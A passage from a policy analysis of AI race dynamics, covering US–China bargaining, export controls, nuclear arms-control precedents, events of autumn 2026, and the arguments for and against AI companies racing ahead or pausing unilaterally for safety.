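| *AI 2040*, Plan A | American restraint, shared growth | Loss of newer chips if the deal fails, for both sides | Before superintelligence |
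| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | A rival that fears to race | Sabotage, which both sides threaten | No treaty needed |

### Export controls as leverage

Chip controls reduce the follower's chance of winning, which makes any given offer more attractive to it. But the controls are not an offer themselves, and if they stay in place whatever China does, signing an agreement would not bring China any relief from them.

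Relaxing the controls would be a real concession. The United States can't take chips back after delivering them, so China would not have to trust a later promise. For the same reason, China could use the chips to cheat. Rented access to American data centres carries the opposite risks, because China would have to trust the United States not to cut it off. A deal might therefore begin with supervised access and move on to chip sales as inspections proved reliable.

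The value of this concession also depends on how much China wants American chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could get with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about how far behind China is, chips better than the H200 would still be a valuable offer, but less so each year.

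### Whether a larger lead helps

Supporters of negotiating from strength expect a large lead to give the United States leverage. Their critics expect it to speed up the race and make the leader less willing to compromise, so they think agreement is easier between rivals with roughly equal capabilities. Keeping the agreement's risk at 10 percent and changing the other numbers in the example shows how each side could be right.

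| Situation | Chance of disaster in a race | Follower's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Racing, for the leader | Racing, for the follower | Joint gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Larger lead, same danger | 40% | 5% | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Larger lead, more careful leader | 20% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Larger lead, follower races harder | 60% | 5% | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
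| Level rivals | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

If the danger stays the same, a larger lead doesn't change how much the two sides gain from a deal, but it changes the terms. The follower would now accept anything above 0.03 instead of 0.12. This is the leverage Amodei and Aschenbrenner had in mind.

If the leader can use its lead to race more safely, the joint gain falls to 0.1. Inspections reduce this gain further because they expose military and commercial secrets. If the two sides together lost 0.12 this way, they would be better off without a deal. Spending a lead on safety may therefore compete with trading it for an agreement. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is far ahead can be less willing to wait for a joint slowdown.

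If the follower responds by racing harder, there is more to gain from an agreement, but failing to reach one does more harm and there is less time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing. If China is not yet racing, an American push for a larger lead could start a race. China's heavy use of distillation shows that it wants to keep up, but not that it wants to reach superintelligence first.

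The commitment problem is smaller when rivals are equally capable, because neither expects to have an unbeatable lead in a few years. But inspections are harder, because a few months of secret work could decide the race. A leader who is a year ahead has time to discover that the follower is cheating and respond.

The size of the lead may matter less than how dangerous the two governments believe a race to be. If a government thinks an agreement would only cut the risk of disaster to both sides from 2 percent to 1 percent, it will not open its data centres to inspection, whether it is ahead, behind or level. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than extending the lead by six months.

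### What nuclear arms control suggests

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented its plan for international control to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and inspect for violations, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

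This is good evidence that a large lead is not enough. The leader asked the follower to open up and stop its programme at the beginning but kept its own advantage until the end, so the follower faced a severe commitment problem. People who favour pressure can reply that the United States applied very little, since it did not threaten the Soviet Union with any particular penalty for refusing. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb and had spies inside the American project, so racing from behind looked like a good option.

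In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, although the United States still had several times as many warheads. The treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had shown both governments how close they could come to disaster. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It did not cover underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections.

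People who think parity makes agreement easier can point to 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles and missile defences. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up by then, so an agreement no longer meant accepting permanent inferiority. But the United States also had leverage, because it was building a missile defence system that Soviet leaders wanted to limit.

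Pressure worked more clearly in Europe. In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new medium-range missiles while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983, but in 1987 the two sides agreed to destroy all missiles of that class and allow inspectors on each other's territory. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power was probably at least as important as the missiles. Reaching the agreement took eight years, far longer than any lead in AI is likely to last.

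The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closer to the coalition Amodei proposed in 2024. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Most countries that joined were far from having a bomb, so they gave up little. China, which already had one, did not join until 1992. An offer of shared benefits may therefore win over countries with no hope of leading in AI more easily than it wins over China, the follower that matters most.

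### US–China contacts in autumn 2026

Altman and Amodei both called for coordination with China before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Neither government wanted a slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

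China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had not produced a formal AI agreement.

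Both governments then announced two modest steps: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical apart from what they call AI. Amodei welcomed the channel.

Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, he said they should have no illusions about their differences (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

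Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's more general view that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

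None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still help indirectly if alerts about serious failures convinced both governments that racing is dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. However, a government may not send an alert if it worries about looking weak or revealing what its models can do.

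### Chinese views

Chinese officials have rejected the September plan but not talks about safety. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the debate over slowing down by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Two weeks later he said China was willing to continue the dialogue with the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

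China's state-run press objects that the plan would preserve the American lead. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. The reaction is understandable, since Amodei also asked Washington in that essay to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

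The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), also quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, who blames zero-sum thinking in the United States and says major economies need to coordinate. Like the follower in the worked example, Ma doubts that the leader would keep its promise. The promises American companies have made so far are mostly voluntary and hard for anyone in China to check.

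The experts quoted in a state newspaper may not be representative, and some leading Chinese scientists are more worried about the technology itself. In March 2024 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and several colleagues joined Western researchers in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This rule addresses a danger close to the one Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent, and the scientists proposed it without asking either country to accept a permanent disadvantage.

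In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?"), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests a narrower subject for the official dialogue, namely what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could check such a rule more easily than a limit on training, because releases are public. But the rule would not slow research inside companies, where automated AI research would take place.

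## Arguments for and against racing ahead in order to be safe

A company without a lead to use for safety work can try to gain one by developing AI faster. People who fear advanced AI disagree sharply about whether it should, because the company would be speeding up the technology it considers dangerous.

### The careful-leader argument

Supporters of racing argue that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Supporters say careless companies would carry on if a careful one dropped out. A careful company in the lead could hold back its own systems at the critical stage and study the most capable models, and governments and rivals would be more likely to listen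 to it.

A lead also pays for caution. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, points out that monitoring a model during training, and delaying whenever something looks risky, both cost money. He thinks a company can afford this only if it has some market power and is ahead of at least the trailing companies. If the leaders paused now, he expects the others to catch up and companies to take more risks. (The start-up Mechanize sponsored his post, but he says his views are independent of it.)

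Roger Dearnaley put hypothetical numbers on the choice in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a company believes that a rushed transition has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and a 60 percent chance in anybody else's. If it has a one-in-three chance of being first, staying in the race makes the overall chance

1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60% ≈ 67%

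compared with 60 percent if it stops. Seven points is a very large gain when the alternative is a catastrophe, so even a company that thinks its own work is dangerous could have a good reason to continue. But this assumes that its presence makes nobody else more reckless. If an extra competitor lowered everybody's chance of success by more than seven points, the company would do more good by staying out.

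In June 2026 Anthropic applied similar reasoning to pauses. Its *When AI builds itself* describes how AI is speeding up the company's research, with engineers shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged between 2021 and 2025. The company wanted developers to have a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or stop. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it conceded that pausing alone would be easier, but argued that this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going.

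How bad losing the lead would be depends on who takes over. Amodei, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic paused for three months, the new leader would probably be another American company. OpenAI also paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, so the two companies may differ in care by less than the 20 points in Dearnaley's example.

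### The acceleration test

Racing to build a lead means giving up time before dangerous AI arrives in order to have more time at the end. Suppose that racing brings dangerous capabilities forward by a months and gives the leader L more months of lead, all of which it spends on safety. If a month of late time is worth w times as much as a month of early time, racing helps only when

w × L > a, or w > a / L

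With a of 12 and L of 4, late time has to be worth more than three times as much as early time.

Time for safety research may be more useful late in the race than early on, because researchers then have the dangerous models to study and can get help from AI. The *AI 2040* roadmap estimates that this help could make safety research about two to five times as fast. But only the leader can use its lead, while academics, governments and every other company can also use time earlier in the race.

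If racing had no effect on followers, a company that sped up by 12 months would gain 12 months of lead, and late time would only have to be worth slightly more than early time. In practice the followers speed up too. They copy the leader's models, and investors give them more money once the leader has shown what is possible. A government that feels threatened may also join in. If all this brings the followers forward by f months, then

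L = a − f

The table shows how quickly the test gets harder when a is 12. The last column applies if the leader has only an even chance of keeping its lead and spending it on safety.

| Followers arrive earlier by | Lead gained | Late time must be worth more than | With an even chance of spending the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months | 1 × early time | 2 × early time |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 × | 4 × |
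| 8 months | 4 months | 3 × | 6 × |
| 9 months | 3 months | 4 × | 8 × |
| 10 months | 2 months | 6 × | 12 × |

In the example with a four-month lead, followers have already advanced eight months. If they copied enough to gain another month, the threshold would rise from three to four. If their government then responded with enough extra chips and money to gain them one more month, the threshold would rise to six, which is more than the roadmap's estimate of AI help could justify by itself.

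Nobody can observe a or f directly, but f can clearly be large. Less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic had both released competing chatbots. Copying matters even more when the follower has little computing power, which is why the AI Futures Project expects slower progress at the American frontier to slow China as well.

The test is easier to pass if rivals would have reached dangerous capabilities at almost the same time, because a company that moves from just behind them to just ahead may bring forward the arrival of those capabilities by only a month or two. It is easier still if the lead comes from better security or defences against distillation, because these increase L without increasing a. Protecting a lead is therefore more likely to pass the test than accelerating to get one.

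### What racing does to rivals

Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose, since at most one side can win. The race might cause a war, because each government would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and might let AI make more military decisions to save time. And people might lose control of AI, because a race takes time and money away from safety research, while secrecy makes it harder to cooperate or to debate the risks publicly.

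A larger lead could make war more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. They could feel pressure to act soon even if Americans regarded the lead as a safety margin. This scenario is speculative, but even a small chance of war between nuclear powers could outweigh the benefit of a few months of safety research.

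Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI in general could escape human control but assuming, when he writes about China, that it will remain an obedient tool of governments. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and that, even if they avoided them, China could dominate democracies militarily. The passage is weaker where it claims that American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, which is hard to accept after the summer's break-ins.

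Talk of an AI race can also do harm before any race begins. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The rhetoric can make governments distrust each other and encourage them to start a race. It also makes careful discussion harder, because anyone who raises a safety concern seems to be helping the other side. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI development as a shared project instead.

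Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and they think this suggests that even it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Their argument applies better to a race between governments for superintelligence than to the commercial race between companies, which is plainly real.

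In a 2023 essay for *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, the AI researcher Katja Grace questioned whether "race" is the right comparison. She imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person sprints because somebody less careful might do it first, and it makes little difference who is in front if the ice breaks.

This analogy's fit depends on how much difference a developer's care can make. The 20-point gap in Dearnaley's example nearly disappears if alignment is so hard that everybody would fail, or so easy that almost everybody would succeed. The argument for having a careful leader is strongest between these extremes, where a lead is also most useful.

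Some people favour racing because they worry that a halt would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is very unlikely, because people would hardly forget about a technology with such large benefits. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, sorted people concerned about AI into two camps. One camp says superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and concludes that its own company or country should build it first. Tegmark belongs to the other, which opposes racing to superintelligence. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this division counterproductive and prefers to frame the choice as between plans. The first is to seek international coordination to stop the race. Someone could support that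 plan and still think a careful company should stay near the front in case coordination fails.

### The charge of self-interest

Every competitor can claim to be the careful one. If three companies each believe that they have an 80 percent chance of success and that the others have 60 percent, at least two of them are wrong. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. All of them gave safety as a reason, and each new company added a competitor.

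*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a version of Plan C. As he describes it, safety-minded companies widen their lead now, pause together when AI is about to become extremely dangerous, and put everything into making one system safe, which they release just before the others catch up. He considers this functionally the same as an openly nationalistic plan to win, because both amount to saying that we are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. He prefers rules that work well when everybody follows them, including people who wrongly believe they are right.

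Alexander, whose defence of Plan C prompted this criticism, replied that he would prefer a pause to racing, ideally one that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the reply but rejects Alexander's comparison with supporting the lesser of two evils. Alexander's order of preference answers part of Buterin's objection, but under Plan C the companies would start widening their lead before anybody knew whether a mutual pause was possible, which could make one harder to negotiate.

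The argument also suits a company that wants to make money. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In September, when Anthropic expected to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion, Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Two months later the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported. Karpf also expects Anthropic to change its proposals if they hinder the company.

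None of this refutes the argument, because a profitable course can also be the safest one, but it is a good reason to discount a company's own estimate of how careful it is. Sincere leaders may not be enough either. 龙's article *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力* ("Rare! 'AI giant' calls for a global pause in AI development, warning that models are gradually becoming able to upgrade themselves") quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who says that AI companies are rarely unified. He says they contain marketers, lawyers and investors, as well as researchers eager for the next model and people who sincerely worry about the future.

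The hardest objection to answer is that a company can always postpone spending its lead, so a leader could sincerely believe the careful-leader argument throughout and never slow down. Racing makes sense only if time for safety work is worth much more late in development than early, and that belief gives the leader a reason to wait a little longer at every stage. Being overtaken also looks most harmful near the end. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might then accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

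### Amodei's "race to the top"

In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic aims for a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to adopt them. He rejects the idea that the company is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can use. It also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, Amodei says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

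There is some evidence that a leading developer can encourage its rivals to adopt safety policies. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Competition can also weaken safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back even if its rivals did not.

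Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A company at the front can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but that its record still supports the overall approach. He says in a footnote that a race to the top works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. If so, a company that wants to influence others has a reason to stay near the front but much less reason to be first.

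Sharing safety methods doesn't require being first either. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so all of them have a reason to spread solutions. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The same should apply between companies, at least for methods that don't also make models more capable.

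Amodei's distinction is clearer for companies than for countries. He says Anthropic does not have to beat its rivals to safe AI, but he also says in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The second claim is a version of the careful-leader argument, so the acceleration test still applies to the United States as a whole. Amodei had written in September that building AI too fast is reckless and that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers. His call for pacing can be read as an attempt to keep the national lead without accelerating further.

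### If one company paused alone

In late 2026, much of this debate was about "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want people at AI companies to stop building dangerous systems, whether or not anybody else stops, and to warn the public. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anybody building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He notes that he and Alexander both want a global pause, so they differ less in practice than it may appear.

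A company could also pause without leaving the race for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that announces a halt to frontier training, and perhaps to smaller capability experiments. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. It moves staff to alignment work and products, so it can keep earning money. The company resumes training if nobody else pauses.

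Many companies would find it more natural to promise to stop if others do. Irving doubts that such a promise is easier to obtain than an actual pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and companies seldom do that.

The numbers from Dearnaley's example can show when a temporary pause would be worthwhile. Suppose that a three-month pause reduces the company's chance of being first from one in three to one in four if nobody follows. The chance of a good outcome then falls by

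1/12 × 20 ≈ 1.7 points

If the others follow, the company keeps its one-in-three chance, and the extra safety work improves everyone's prospects by, say, 10 percentage points. Pausing is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the others will follow. This calculation leaves out the benefit of the company's own safety work if it pauses alone, which favors pausing, and the possibility that a failed attempt would make the next one less convincing, which counts against it.

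A company's pause can help even if no other company joins it. In Gan's model, one company's restraint considerably reduced the chance of catastrophe, partly because its two rivals then raced less hard. Real rivals might behave differently. When Anthropic announced its training delay in November, OpenAI echoed its calls for guardrails (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but supporting rules is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than delaying a model.

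The immediate American pause that Lifland recommends would also be conditional. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. Unlike racing first and pausing later, this plan uses some of the lead to find out whether China would cooperate. China could draw out the negotiations while it catches up, so the United States would need to decide in advance how long to wait.

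### Signs of a sincere argument

Nobody outside a company can see its motives, but some behaviour is hard to explain if the safety argument is only an excuse. A sincere company would be expected to do most of the following:

- Fix a spending rule before the lead exists, with a named trigger, a minimum length and an outside judge. This is the best protection against endless postponement. Anthropic's lead clause lacks the last two.
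- Spend some of the lead early. A company that never gives up a month when the stakes are low is unlikely to give up six when they are high. Anthropic's November delay counts in its favour, since no incident prompted it.
- Show where the computing power goes. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training. Independent auditors could answer that question.
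- Prefer ways of gaining a lead that do not speed up the field. Better security passes the acceleration test more easily than a larger training run.
- Give safety methods to rivals, even when this helps them catch up commercially. The careful-leader argument is about how the transition goes, so a safer rival should be good news.
- Say what evidence would change its mind. Amodei has not said which test results would persuade him that Anthropic should stop. A company should also say what would convince it that a rival was just as careful, because it would then have much less reason to stay ahead.
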